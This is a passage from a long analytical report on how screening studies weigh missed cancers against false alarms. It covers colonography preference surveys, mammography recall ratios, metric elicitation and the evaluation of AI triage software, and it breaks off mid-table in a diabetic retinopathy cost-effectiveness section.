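| Cancer, patients | 85 points | 4,250 | 2,750 to over 4,250 | 4,242 |
| Cancer, professionals | 25 points | 1,250 | 750 to 2,250 | 1,248 |
| Cancer, both groups | 45 points | 2,250 | 1,250 to over 4,250 | 2,246 |
| Polyps, patients | 55 points | 22 | 6 to 26 | 16.5 |
| Polyps, professionals | 15 points | 6 | 2 to 10 | 4.5 |
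| Polyps, both groups | 15 points | 6 | 3 to 22 | 4.5 |

The last column differs from the published one because Boone and colleagues seem to have left out a factor of (1 − p). They assumed that 25% of people screened have polyps, so 1,250 of 5,000 people have them and 3,750 do not. A 10-point gain in sensitivity finds 125 more people with polyps, and a 15-point loss of specificity adds 562.5 false alarms, or 4.5 for each extra person found. Applying the 15 points to all 5,000 people, including those with polyps, gives the published 6. Every polyp figure they published is consistent with this calculation. The omission makes almost no difference for cancer, because 4,990 of the 5,000 people do not have it.

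The figure of 6 may still describe what some respondents agreed to. The list of cancer questions uses the same shortcut, counting a five-point loss of specificity as 250 extra false alarms per 5,000 people. If the polyp pictures used it too, respondents who relied on the pictures accepted six false alarms per case, while those who relied on the percentages accepted 4.5.

### How far to trust the cancer figure

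For cancer, a quarter of the respondents (30 of 122) always chose the enhanced scan, even when it sent 90% of healthy people for a colonoscopy. Of these 30, 27 were patients, and they tended to be older and have less formal education. The researchers had expected some of this after a pilot, so they showed extra slides about the harms to anyone who accepted the worst specificity. About a third of those people then changed their minds.

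Boone and colleagues kept the remaining refusers in the analysis and counted them as willing to accept more false alarms than the experiment offered. This is reasonable, since a median does not require exact values for the highest responses. But the median patient's tipping point was the largest loss offered, so the 4,250 reflects the questionnaire's upper limit.

A scan with 10% specificity is hardly worth having. If colonoscopy misses nothing, sending all 5,000 people straight to it would find 1.5 more cancers than the standard scan and cause about 4,740 more false alarms, or 3,160 per extra cancer. Anyone who would accept more false alarms than that per extra cancer, including the median patient, should want a colonoscopy instead of the standard scan. The patients' answers about polyps imply the same preference, because they are above the crossover of about 12.8 false alarms per extra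 case. Some patients may have wanted a colonoscopy, but the experiment did not offer one.

At one perforation per 500 colonoscopies, 2,250 false alarms would also cause four or five perforated bowels for each extra cancer found, and 4,250 would cause eight or nine. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out.

Another difficulty is that most of the gap between cancer and polyps comes from prevalence. Respondents gave up three times as much specificity for cancer as for polyps (45 points against 15), but the ratio for cancer is about 500 times as large (2,246 against 4.5). The remaining factor of 166 comes from the class-balancing weight, which is 499 for cancer and 3 for polyps. If people mainly compared the percentages, the experiment would produce an enormous ratio for any rare disease, whatever they thought of the disease.

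Respondents also said what they would pay for ten more points of sensitivity with no loss of specificity, and their answers follow the same pattern. The median was £201 to £500 for cancer and £101 to £200 for polyps. But the better cancer scan helps one person in 5,000 and the better polyp scan one in 40, so these answers amount to at least £1 million per cancer and £4,000 to £8,000 per person with polyps. Cancer is much worse than a polyp, which surely explains part of the difference. Repeating the questions with a different prevalence would show how much, because people who understood the counts should accept a smaller loss of specificity for a rarer disease.

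### Patients or professionals

Patients accepted more than three times as many false alarms as professionals did, for both cancer and polyps. Boone and colleagues give an argument for each group but do not choose between them. Clinicians request the tests and understand the consequences best, while patients undergo the tests and, as part of society, pay for them.

To combine the groups, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples with equal numbers of patients and professionals. For polyps, the combined median was 15 points, the same as the professionals' answer. The later software study therefore used the professionals' weight, although the researchers described it as giving both groups equal precedence. A combined median can match one group's median when that group's answers are bunched together and the other's are widely spread.

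Plumb, Boone and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of Extracolonic Pathologic Findings with CT Colonography*, found an even larger gap. CT colonography also shows the organs around the bowel, where it sometimes finds a cancer but much more often finds something harmless that needs checking. They asked 52 patients and 50 professionals whether the scan should cover these organs if doing so would find one curable cancer per 600 people. False alarms led to more scans in one version of the experiment and to biopsies, endoscopies or surgery in the other.

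Professionals accepted a median of 240 unnecessary scans or 30 unnecessary invasive procedures per cancer found. The median patient accepted the maximum of 599 for both scans and procedures. Of the 102 participants, 61 would not trade at all when the consequence was more scans. Even when the researchers added a risk of death equal to the chance of finding a cancer, 24 people, 23 of them patients, still wanted the wider scan.

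Part of this gap comes from the questions, since patients chose for themselves or for a close friend or relative, while professionals chose the test best suited to screening a population. A doctor might want the wider scan for her own father but still oppose it as a policy. Age could matter too, since all the professionals were under 55 and almost all the patients were in their sixties. Plumb and colleagues think medical knowledge explains more of the difference than age, and they advise future researchers to treat patients and professionals as separate groups from the start.

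That advice seems right for any weight that will be used in an evaluation. Patients and professionals probably differ both in values, where patients' views should count for more, and in knowledge, where professionals' views should, and pooling their answers cannot separate the two. Patients also differ among themselves. The 27 who refused every trade on cancer would want a different test from the quarter who accepted a loss of 55 points or less. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) found similar divisions in job matching, where the preferences of 837 people about performance measures fell into distinct clusters. Most people favoured measures such as specificity or precision, and smaller clusters favoured fairness.

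### The weight in the software study

Computer-aided detection software marks possible polyps on a scan. It helps radiologists find more polyps but also produces more false alarms, so evaluating it requires a ratio for weighing one against the other. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015) took this ratio from the survey.

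They combined two earlier studies in which radiologists had read stored scans with and without the software, so nothing in it affected a patient's care. Ten of the radiologists had no experience of CT colonography and 16 did. All 26 had read the same 102 scans, 56 of which showed at least one polyp. The primary outcome, which the researchers specified in advance, was

net benefit of the software = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1 ÷ W) × (1 − p) ÷ p

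where W is the survey's ratio, 6, and p is 25%, the prevalence they expected in real screening (it was 55% among the study's scans). This is ordinary net benefit divided by the prevalence, so the result is in points of sensitivity. Since (1 − p) ÷ p is 3, each point of lost specificity cancels half a point of gained sensitivity. The formula includes the (1 − p) that is missing from the survey's figures. Fed the survey's own answer, 15 points of specificity for 10 of sensitivity, it breaks even at a W of 4.5.

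With the software, the inexperienced radiologists' sensitivity rose by 14.1 points and their specificity fell by 6.1. The net benefit was 11.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 18.9. That is equivalent to finding 2.8 more people with polyps per 100 screened, with no additional false alarms. For the experienced radiologists, sensitivity rose by 4.6 points and specificity fell by 2.7, and the net benefit of 3.2 points was not statistically significant.

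The published changes are enough to recalculate the outcome for other weights. The interval below at W = 6 is the published one. The others are approximate and treat the two changes as independent. The same method reproduces the published interval to within 0.1.

| W | Source of the weight | Inexperienced radiologists | Experienced radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal weights | −4.2 (−23.3 to 14.9) | −3.5 |
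| 3 | Expert opinion, in an earlier analysis | 8.0 (−1.4 to 17.4) | 1.9 |
| 4.5 | Survey, recomputed | 10.0 (1.7 to 18.3) | 2.8 |
| 6 | Survey, professionals and both groups | 11.2 (3.1 to 18.9) | 3.2 |
| 22 | Survey, patients | 13.3 (5.9 to 20.6) | 4.2 |

On average, the software helps the inexperienced radiologists at any W above 1.3 and the experienced ones at any W above 1.8. Nearly everyone in the survey would put the ratio for polyps higher than that, so the choice of weight is unlikely to change the direction of the result. The main finding, for the inexperienced radiologists, is statistically significant only at a W of about 3.5 or more. It remains significant after correcting the survey's arithmetic, but it would probably have missed significance with the weight of 3 used in an earlier analysis of some of the same data. The experienced radiologists' result is not significant at any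 weight, because the interval for even their gain in sensitivity alone included zero.

Specifying the weight in advance is meant to stop researchers from picking whichever one gives the best result. The protection was weaker than usual here, because the team had already published results from these radiologists and knew that the software raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. But they took the weight from a survey they had published two years earlier, which had nothing to do with the software, so there is little reason to suspect that they chose it to get the result they wanted.

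A bigger concern is that the weight may not fit the outcome. The survey asked about polyps of at least 6 mm, but the study's primary outcome counted patients with polyps of any size, and in 19 of the 56 patients with polyps the largest was 5 mm or smaller. Missing a polyp that small is less serious, which argues for a lower W. Boone and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that clinicians disagree about which sizes need a colonoscopy. When they counted only polyps of at least 6 mm, the net benefit for inexperienced radiologists was 9.9 points, and the interval only just excluded zero (0.1 to 19.2).

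They also argue that W could have been higher than 6, because screening finds cancers as well as polyps. At the survey's prevalences, a ten-point gain in sensitivity finds one cancer for every 125 people with polyps, and averaging the two weights in that proportion gives a W of 22 to 24. Most of that average comes from the cancer weight, which is the least reliable number in the survey.

### Why they did not use AUC

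The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses such software, prefers evaluations that use AUC. In *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) use data from the ten inexperienced radiologists to argue against AUC for this kind of study.

Calculating a radiologist's AUC requires a score for every patient. The radiologists gave each suspected polyp a confidence score from 1 to 100, but gave no score when they saw nothing, so the statistician had to enter a zero. As a result, only 15% to 47% of the 107 patients contributed to the shape of each radiologist's curve, and the rest of the curve was extrapolated. For one radiologist, three standard ways of calculating AUC from the same scores gave 0.74, 0.92 and 0.95. That range of 0.21 is larger than the difference between two tests in a published study, which is typically about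 0.07.

The AUC can also depend heavily on a few false alarms. Without the software, the median radiologist raised two false alarms. One radiologist, reading with the software, raised two with confidence scores of 40 and 50, and had an AUC of 0.84. Changing both scores to 70 increased the AUC to 0.96, though the radiologist would have sent the same patients for colonoscopy.

With the software, changes in AUC often did not match changes in the radiologists' clinical decisions. Three radiologists gained 13 to 22 points of sensitivity and lost 4 to 15 points of specificity, and their AUC fell. A fourth gained 4 points of specificity and no sensitivity, but had one of the largest rises in AUC. Mallett and colleagues count the first three as improvements because patients and clinicians value sensitivity more than specificity, so their argument depends on the survey. With W = 6, all three had a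 positive net benefit, of 11 to 16.5 points, but with W = 1, two of them were clearly worse off using the software. AUC also includes a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, but it is hard to see and nobody chose it.

Defenders of AUC reply that if a radiologist's curve is the same with and without the software, the software has only made the radiologist readier to call something a polyp, which an instruction could do without the software. Mallett and colleagues answer that a microscope also changes what a person can detect, and nobody calls that irrelevant. The defenders' argument has some force for spots that the radiologist saw and dismissed, but an instruction cannot help with a polyp that the radiologist never noticed. Most of the examples come from five of the ten radiologists, and the researchers chose them to illustrate the problems. The objections about missing scores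 apply to people searching images for something that may not be there, not to a model that gives every patient a probability.

### Letting an algorithm ask the questions

Machine-learning researchers have developed a similar method, apparently independently, which they call metric elicitation (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018, *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*). A person, such as a doctor choosing a cancer classifier, sees the errors of two classifiers and says which is better. An algorithm uses each answer to choose the next pair, and finally estimates the weights that best match the person's preferences.

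Each R has its own best decision threshold, so we can find a person's R by finding the threshold whose errors they like best. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, their satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls. The person compares classifiers at five evenly spaced thresholds, and the algorithm keeps the half of the range that must contain the peak and repeats the process. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the precision required, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

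A simpler version works directly on R. Suppose a person's R is 20, though neither they nor the researcher knows it, and the researcher assumes only that it lies between 1 and 256. Each question offers a choice between screen A and screen B, which finds 10 more cases but raises more false alarms. The researcher sets the number of extra false alarms per extra case at the midpoint of the remaining range, measured in doublings.

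| Question | Extra false alarms for 10 more cases | Answer | R must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | B | 16 and 256 |
| 2 | 640 | A | 16 and 64 |
| 3 | 320 | A | 16 and 32 |
| 4 | 226 | A | 16 and 22.6 |
| 5 | 190 | B | 19 and 22.6 |

Five answers place R within a range of about 20%, but the search never rechecks an earlier answer. If the person wrongly chooses A on the first question, the search ends just below 16 even if every later answer is correct. The colonography survey went through all its levels in random order, which takes longer but can reveal people who contradict themselves. Someone who refuses every trade would choose B five times, and the search would report an R of 215 to 256, which is only the top of the range and not a measurement of that person's R.

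Hiranandani and colleagues tested their method with simulated answers generated from a known set of weights, and it recovered the weights almost exactly. They also proved that the error stays small if people answer wrongly only when two classifiers are nearly equal in value. Neither result shows that a person has a stable R. In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) extended the method to features such as price and speed, which would matter to a clinic buying software. They too used only simulated answers.

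Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try it on people. Ten volunteers aged 25 to 28, none of whom reported more than some knowledge of healthcare, compared breast cancer classifiers using charts of the results per 100 patients. Six ended with an R of 6 or 7, two with about 2, and two with about 31. The search stopped once it had narrowed the threshold to a range about three percentage points wide. That is precise enough for an R of 7, but an R of 31 could have been anything from 20 to 63, and the search could not have distinguished an R of 100 from the 2,250 in the colonography survey.

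Each volunteer then answered 15 more questions, and the elicited weights predicted between 73% and 100% of their answers. Ali and colleagues note that it is unclear how accurate this is without a baseline. A cruder rule, such as always preferring the classifier that misses fewer cancers, might have predicted many of the same answers.

In interviews afterwards, all ten volunteers said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found comparing two classifiers easier than naming a ratio, which supports asking for comparisons but does not show that the resulting numbers are right. They wanted the charts to show sensitivity as well as the number of cancers found. As with colonography, the choice between percentages and counts could change the answer, and nobody has yet tested by how much.

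*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) also halves the range with each answer, but it questions using tables of errors at all, because an arbitrary pair of tables may describe classifiers that could not exist. It proposes instead to show people the predictions two classifiers make on a realistic set of cases. For bowel screening, that might mean a list of a hundred patients, showing which ones each scan would send for colonoscopy and what the doctor would find.

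## Mammography: a weight inferred from how radiologists read

The colonography researchers found their ratio by asking people to choose between tests. Radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) make a similar choice when they decide which women to recall for more tests. Each radiologist has a cut-off for recall, and researchers can work backwards from it to a ratio. A missed case here is a woman with breast cancer whom the radiologist does not recall, and a false alarm is a healthy woman who comes back for more images and sometimes a biopsy.

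### From a slope to a ratio

If a radiologist scores every mammogram for suspicion, anyone who later learns which women had cancer can calculate sensitivity and the false alarm rate at each possible cut-off. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy women above the cut-off, or one minus specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, and AUC is the area under it. The curve is steep at first because the most suspicious mammograms mostly belong to women with cancer. It flattens as the cut-off falls and the extra recalls find fewer cancers.

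The slope at the radiologist's own cut-off is the sensitivity gained for a small rise in the false alarm rate. Suppose 590 of 100,000 women have cancer and the slope is 1.03. If the radiologist lowers the cut-off until the false alarm rate is one percentage point higher, 994 more healthy women come back for tests. Sensitivity rises by 1.03 points, which is 6.1 more cancers. Each extra cancer therefore costs about 164 extra false alarms. In general,

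R = (1 − p) ÷ (p × slope).

If this radiologist chose the best cut-off, R must be about 164, meaning that a missed cancer is as bad as about 164 false alarms. A radiologist who put R at 300 should have recalled more women, and one who put it at 50 should have recalled fewer. The same formula gives an R of 84 at a stricter cut-off where the slope is 2, and 337 at a looser one where the slope is 0.5.

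### 162 false alarms per cancer

Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, applied this formula to the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), a large American comparison of film and digital mammography. They estimated that finding a cancer was worth 162 times as much as correctly leaving a healthy woman alone. The error was 14% either way, which gives a range of roughly 139 to 185. They describe this as broadly consistent with earlier values other researchers obtained by other methods.

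The 14% understates the uncertainty. For the same women and radiologists, the estimated ratio ranged from 66 to 227 depending on the rating scale, how long the researchers waited for missed cancers to appear, the mathematical form of the curve and how much of the curve they fitted. Abbey and colleagues argue for the choices that give 162.

At a ratio of 162, the decision threshold is a 0.61% risk of cancer, almost the same as the 0.59% prevalence in the trial. The radiologist should therefore recall almost any woman whose images do not lower her risk below the average. Most healthy women would still not be recalled, because their mammograms do lower it.

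It also means the inferred weight nearly equals the class-balancing weight, which is 168 at this prevalence. Abbey and colleagues point out that judging mammography by their ratio therefore gives results similar to Youden's index. The match is probably a coincidence, since the class-balancing weight depends only on how common the cancer is.

In *Comparative Statistical Properties of Expected Utility and Area Under the ROC Curve*, Abbey, Gallas and colleagues (2014) tested whether using the ratio changes what researchers conclude. They re-analysed six reader studies, in which radiologists had scored the same mammograms with different technologies, first by AUC and then by expected utility. Expected utility here is the highest value of

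sensitivity − 1.03 × false alarm rate

anywhere on a reader's curve, where 1.03 is the slope implied by the earlier estimates.

The two measures gave statistically significant results in the same comparisons. The curves for two technologies crossed for 59% of readers, so the measures could disagree, but they ranked the technologies differently only 6% of the time. Expected utility was slightly more efficient, equivalent to needing about 7% fewer readers.

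This is good evidence that choosing between AUC and a ratio of about 162 rarely matters in studies like these. It is weak evidence about other ratios, because a slope near 1 corresponds to a point near the middle of the bend in the curve. At a ratio of 25, the slope would be nearly 7, and only the steep left-hand end of each curve would matter. The measure is also calculated at the best cut-off on the readers' curve, whether or not they would use it in a clinic, so a technology that made radiologists recall far too many women could still score well. One of the six studies tested how well readers told malignant from benign abnormalities, rather than screening. The researchers used the screening ratio there because they knew of no estimate for diagnosis.

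### What women said, and what later papers quoted

Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, asked women directly how many false alarms would be acceptable for each life saved. They posted a questionnaire to a random sample in 1997 and analysed answers from 479 women with no history of breast cancer. Sixty-three percent answered 500 or more, and 37% answered 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated that the actual number was between 30 and 200.

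Almost all of the women knew that false alarms happen, and their median estimate of the chance of one over ten years of annual screening was 20%. The 76 who had had a biopsy that found no cancer were just as tolerant, with 39% accepting 10,000 or more false alarms. But 62% did not want to take false alarms into account at all when deciding about screening, so many of the women who gave very high answers may have been refusing to make the trade-off rather than stating a ratio.

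The meaning of the 500 changed as other researchers cited it. Boone and colleagues, introducing their bowel cancer survey, wrote that women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms "to avoid a single missed cancer". A year later, Mallett and colleagues wrote that women would exchange 500 false positives "for one additional cancer". Both cite the American survey, which asked about lives saved rather than cancers detected.

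Screening has to find more than one extra cancer to save a life, because many women whose cancer is found by screening would have survived anyway and some die despite treatment. If it has to find ten extra cancers to save one life, 500 false alarms per life saved works out to 50 per extra cancer found, or 25 if it has to find 20.

The later papers also treated "500 or more" as 500, an error in the other direction. Since 63% accepted at least 500 and only 37% accepted 10,000, the median woman's limit was between the two. With ten cancers per life saved, that is between 50 and 1,000 false alarms per cancer. The inferred 162 falls inside this range, but the range is so wide that almost any proposed ratio would too.

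Neither of the later papers used the 500 in a calculation, so the mistake did not affect their results. But Boone and colleagues presented it as similar to their own finding of 2,250 false alarms per cancer for bowel cancer. A reader looking for a mammography weight could easily take 500 from either paper and apply it to the wrong unit.

The wording of a question can also produce a much lower number. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European choice experiment with 1,018 women, over 60% of whom accepted a 20% false alarm rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is about seven false alarms per cancer, but it is a trade these women would accept rather than the worst one they would accept, so it does not establish a ratio of 7.

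The same review reports conflicting evidence on how long the harm from a false alarm lasts. Three years after their false alarms, 671 women followed in two European studies were still worse off psychologically than women with negative results. An American study found that the extra anxiety was gone within a year.

### Dutch radiologists and a much lower ratio

The same method does not give a similar weight in the Netherlands, which suggests that 162 does not measure how bad it is to miss a breast cancer.

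Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, asked 21 Dutch radiologists to score each mammogram for suspicion during their normal work. The final data included 40,829 readings, 315 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists called 2.26% of the mammograms abnormal. The researchers then estimated how many cancers each radiologist would find at higher and lower rates. Their estimates for changes of 0.5 and 1 percentage point show the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms at each step.

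| Share of mammograms called abnormal | Extra cancers found per 1,000 readings | Extra false alarms per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|
| From 1.26% to 1.76% | 0.38 | 12 |
| From 1.76% to 2.26% | 0.27 | 18 |
| From 2.26% to 2.76% | 0.14 | 35 |
| From 2.76% to 3.26% | 0.15 | 32 |

A radiologist who chooses 2.26% would accept 18 false alarms for another cancer but not 35. The American ratio is five to nine times as high. The Dutch figures are rough because each half-point step corresponds to only about 6 to 16 cancers in the data, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

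Differences between the programmes could justify some of it. Two radiologists read every Dutch mammogram, so a miss by one is less serious because the other may catch it. But Dutch women wait two years for their next mammogram, while many American women have one every year, and a longer wait makes a miss more serious.

Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the Dutch radiologists seem to optimise the trade-off. They argue that the curve bends sharply just below a recall rate of 2.26%, so a lower rate would miss many cancers and a higher rate would find few more. But the bend only shows where extra recalls become less productive. Whether they are still worth making depends on the ratio, and at a ratio of 162 the Dutch radiologists should recall many more women.

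Another explanation for the gap is that radiologists do not choose their cut-offs freely. In 2005 a simulation study of Dutch screening found that recalling more women would detect many more cancers, and the programme advised its radiologists to raise the recall rate from 1% to about 2%. The current target is below 2.5%. The ratio inferred from Dutch readings is therefore largely the ratio implied by the target. Raising the recall rate must also have raised the inferred ratio, although nobody had changed their mind about how bad a missed cancer is.

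Targets for recall rates vary widely. English guidelines set an achievable level below 7% for a woman's first screen and below 3% for later ones. American researchers have proposed optimal ranges of 12% to 14%, 7% to 9% and, for one centre, 3% to 4%. Across European programmes, between 1.4% and 9.6% of women tested positive at later screens. Inferring a ratio from each programme would therefore give many different values for the same disease.

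Liability probably raises the American ratio. A radiologist is much more likely to be sued over a missed cancer than over a needless recall, so a lower cut-off protects the radiologist even where it does not help the patient. The slope reflects both motives without distinguishing them, so an inferred weight of 162 would include the cost of lawsuits, which most people would not want in a measure of harm to patients.

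### When radiologists differ in skill

The formula also assumes that the researcher has the right curve. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Researchers had often assumed that doctors who make different decisions about similar patients must have different preferences. Chan and colleagues allowed skill to vary too, and used both how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia and the cases each one missed.

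Their model implies that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false diagnosis, so R is above 1. It also implies that less skilled radiologists should, and do, choose lower cut-offs. In the extreme case, a radiologist who could not tell one X-ray from another could only flag everyone or no one, and would flag everyone if R × p were greater than 1 − p. A radiologist with some skill is less uncertain and can safely clear more patients.

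Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses. *Missed diagnoses*, Stanford University's account of the same research, reports that skill explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases and that the data covered more than 4 million potential cases.

Differences in skill are a serious problem for anyone who infers a ratio by comparing radiologists. Suppose two radiologists read mammograms at a prevalence of 0.59%, both consider a missed cancer as bad as 168 false alarms, and both choose the best cut-off. If their scores follow bell curves, the better one might have a sensitivity of 89% and a false alarm rate of 11%, and the other 84% and 16%. Because the second radiologist raises more false alarms and also misses more cancers, a single ROC curve drawn through the two points would slope down, which implies a negative ratio.

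The Dutch researchers reduced this problem by plotting a curve for each radiologist before averaging. Pooling many readers' scores into one curve does not reduce it in the same way. Chan and colleagues also found that policies to improve skill work better than uniform guidelines on when to diagnose, which is an argument against giving every radiologist the same recall target.

### Using the ratio to judge AI

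Four FDA scientists and Abbey have since used the inferred ratio to evaluate AI software that removes low-risk mammograms so that no radiologist reads them (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023, *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*). Researchers usually test such software on old mammograms by assuming that radiologists would have made the same decisions on the ones they still read. In such a simulation, the software can only remove recalls, so sensitivity can only fall and specificity can only rise. Researchers need a ratio to judge whether the result is better.

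They used a ratio of 162 for an American study. They had no European ratio for a Norwegian study, so they estimated one from the Dutch data from 2005. On a graph of cancers detected against women recalled, they measured the slope at 3.2%, the Norwegian recall rate. The slope of this graph is 1 ÷ (1 + R), where R is the ratio, so they could calculate R without knowing how many cancers the radiologists missed. This gave a ratio of 111.

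The estimate of 111 is much weaker than the estimate of 162. It combines a Norwegian recall rate with a Dutch curve from film mammograms that radiologists read in a laboratory. Newer Dutch data, from digital mammograms in real screening, give about 32 at nearly the same recall rate, though for single readers rather than pairs.

Both studies reported enough to work out the ratio at which removing mammograms breaks even. Below that ratio, the software improves on radiologists alone.

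| Study | Share of mammograms removed | Cancers lost per 100,000 | False alarms avoided per 100,000 | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 10% | 4 | 397 | 113 |
| American | 30% | 18 | 1,291 | 71 |
| American | 50% | 55 | 2,483 | 45 |
| American | 70% | 103 | 3,773 | 37 |
| Norwegian | 30% | 10 | 590 | 59 |
| Norwegian | 50% | 30 | 1,070 | 36 |
| Norwegian | 70% | 80 | 1,920 | 24 |

The software makes screening worse in every row at ratios of 162 and 111, but better in every row at a ratio of 20, even before counting the radiologists' time. Fan and colleagues' finding that the software brings no significant improvement therefore depends on the ratio. In the one exception, from the American study, the software came out very slightly ahead at the main threshold its developers reported, which removed 19% of mammograms, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

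Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the weight of 162 depends on the curve-fitting method and ignores differences between women, such as breast density and family risk. They also note that radiologists would probably change their cut-offs if the software removed the easy cases, because cancer would be more common among the rest. The simulations therefore give a lower limit on how well the software and radiologists could work together.

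A deeper problem is that calculating the ratio means assuming the radiologists' current cut-off is the best one, so the ratio can't show that they recall too many or too few women. Software that only moves screening along the same curve will therefore always look worse than current practice, even if the current cut-off is wrong.

### Where thresholds for AI come from

In the American and Norwegian studies, most thresholds corresponded to a share of mammograms to remove, such as 30%, 50% or 70%. This suits a clinic that is short of radiologists, but it adds a trade-off that R does not cover, between reading workload and missed cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a newer Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. Using AI to decide which ones need a radiologist's second reading could cut human reading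 by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

At the 0.61% detection rate in the earlier Norwegian study, that would mean about 16 missed cancers and 140,000 fewer readings per 100,000 women, or some 8,500 fewer readings per missed cancer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the radiologists would do with the time. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that a small loss of utility might be acceptable for a large cut in reading. In their Norwegian example, removing 70% of mammograms lowered utility by about 10%, equivalent to missing 62 of the 610 cancers found per 100,000 women with no benefit except the time saved.

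A developer can instead set the AI to match the radiologists' sensitivity or their false alarm rate. If the AI is better at reading mammograms, neither kind of matching preserves how the radiologists weigh missed cancers against false alarms. The table uses the weaker radiologist from the earlier example and an AI that reads as well as the stronger one.

| Reader | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Implied R |
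|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.1% | 15.9% | 168 |
| AI with the same sensitivity | 84.1% | 6.7% | 90 |
| AI with the same false alarm rate | 93.3% | 15.9% | 315 |
| AI with the same R | 89.4% | 10.6% | 168 |

Matching sensitivity uses all of the AI's advantage to avoid false alarms, and matching the false alarm rate uses all of it to find cancers. A radiologist with a ratio of 168 would want some of each. At that ratio, though, either kind of matching gives a weighted loss only about 7% higher than the best threshold does, and all three AI settings are far better than the radiologist alone.

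A threshold may also not transfer between clinics. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) covers 22,673 screenings on machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. If the scores differ between machines, the same threshold gives a different balance of errors on each, and therefore a different implied ratio. Van der Waal and colleagues say that any programme that introduces AI will have to reassess its balance between cancers found and false alarms.

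The best evidence for AI in mammography comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. AI-supported screening was therefore better at any ratio used to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. Interim results had also shown 44% less reading for the radiologists, according to a report by ecancer.

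It is still unclear what kinds of extra cancers the AI helped to find. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding one leads to treatment she did not need. Only 7% of the women in Schwartz and colleagues' survey knew that such cancers exist. Once the researchers had explained one type, 60% wanted to take it into account. A ratio that counts every detected cancer as a benefit leaves out the harm of unnecessary treatment. Cancers that appear between screens are a better test than the number detected, because a screen should have caught them or they grew quickly afterwards. In the Swedish trial they were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

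## Diabetic retinopathy: a threshold chosen by an economic model

The weights inferred from radiologists' cut-offs and those computed from tuberculosis death rates both reduce each error to a single number. A health-economic model instead simulates what happens to people in the years after a screen catches or misses their disease. Researchers add up the costs and health effects at many thresholds and choose the threshold that gives the best value.

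Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. People can lose their sight if it isn't found and treated early, so screening programmes regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. Software can now grade the photographs. A missed case occurs when the software fails to flag someone with "referable" retinopathy, which needs a specialist. A false alarm occurs when it sends someone to a specialist unnecessarily.

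### How the model weighs an error

These models usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health. Researchers give each state of health a utility, a value that is 1 for full health and 0 for death, and multiply it by the years spent in that state. Ten years at a utility of 0.8 equal 8 QALYs.

The simulation is often a Markov model, in which each patient is in one of a few health states and has a set probability of moving to another each year. The software's sensitivity affects how many people with the disease go on to treatment, and its specificity affects how many people without it add to the cost by attending unnecessary appointments.

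Someone must then decide how much money a QALY is worth, which economists call the willingness to pay. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of one option over another divided by the extra QALYs. Net monetary benefit combines the two as

QALYs gained × willingness to pay − extra cost,

and the threshold with the highest net monetary benefit has the best value. The model still contains a cost ratio. If v is the willingness to pay for a QALY,

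The weight of a missed case relative to a false alarm is R = (v × QALYs lost by missing a case + money lost by missing it) ÷ (v × QALYs lost through a false alarm + money lost through it), where v is the monetary value of one QALY.

### The most accurate threshold and the best-value one

In *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a Chinese programme that screened 251,535 people with diabetes. Human graders had found referable retinopathy in 18,709 of them (7.4%). The researchers ran one AI model on the photographs with 1,100 combinations of thresholds and simulated 30 years of annual screening for each, starting at an average age of 60.

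The threshold Wang and colleagues call the most accurate had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 87.7%. The best-value threshold had a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 80.4%. It would cost $14.8 million more than the most accurate threshold over the 30 years and gain 839 QALYs, or $17,681 per QALY. They set the willingness to pay at $30,828 per QALY, three times China's economic output per person. The table compares some of their thresholds with the most accurate one. Its last column uses a willingness to pay equal to output per person.

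| Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra cost ($ million) | Extra QALYs | Net benefit at $30,828 per QALY ($ million) | Net benefit at $10,276 per QALY ($ million) |
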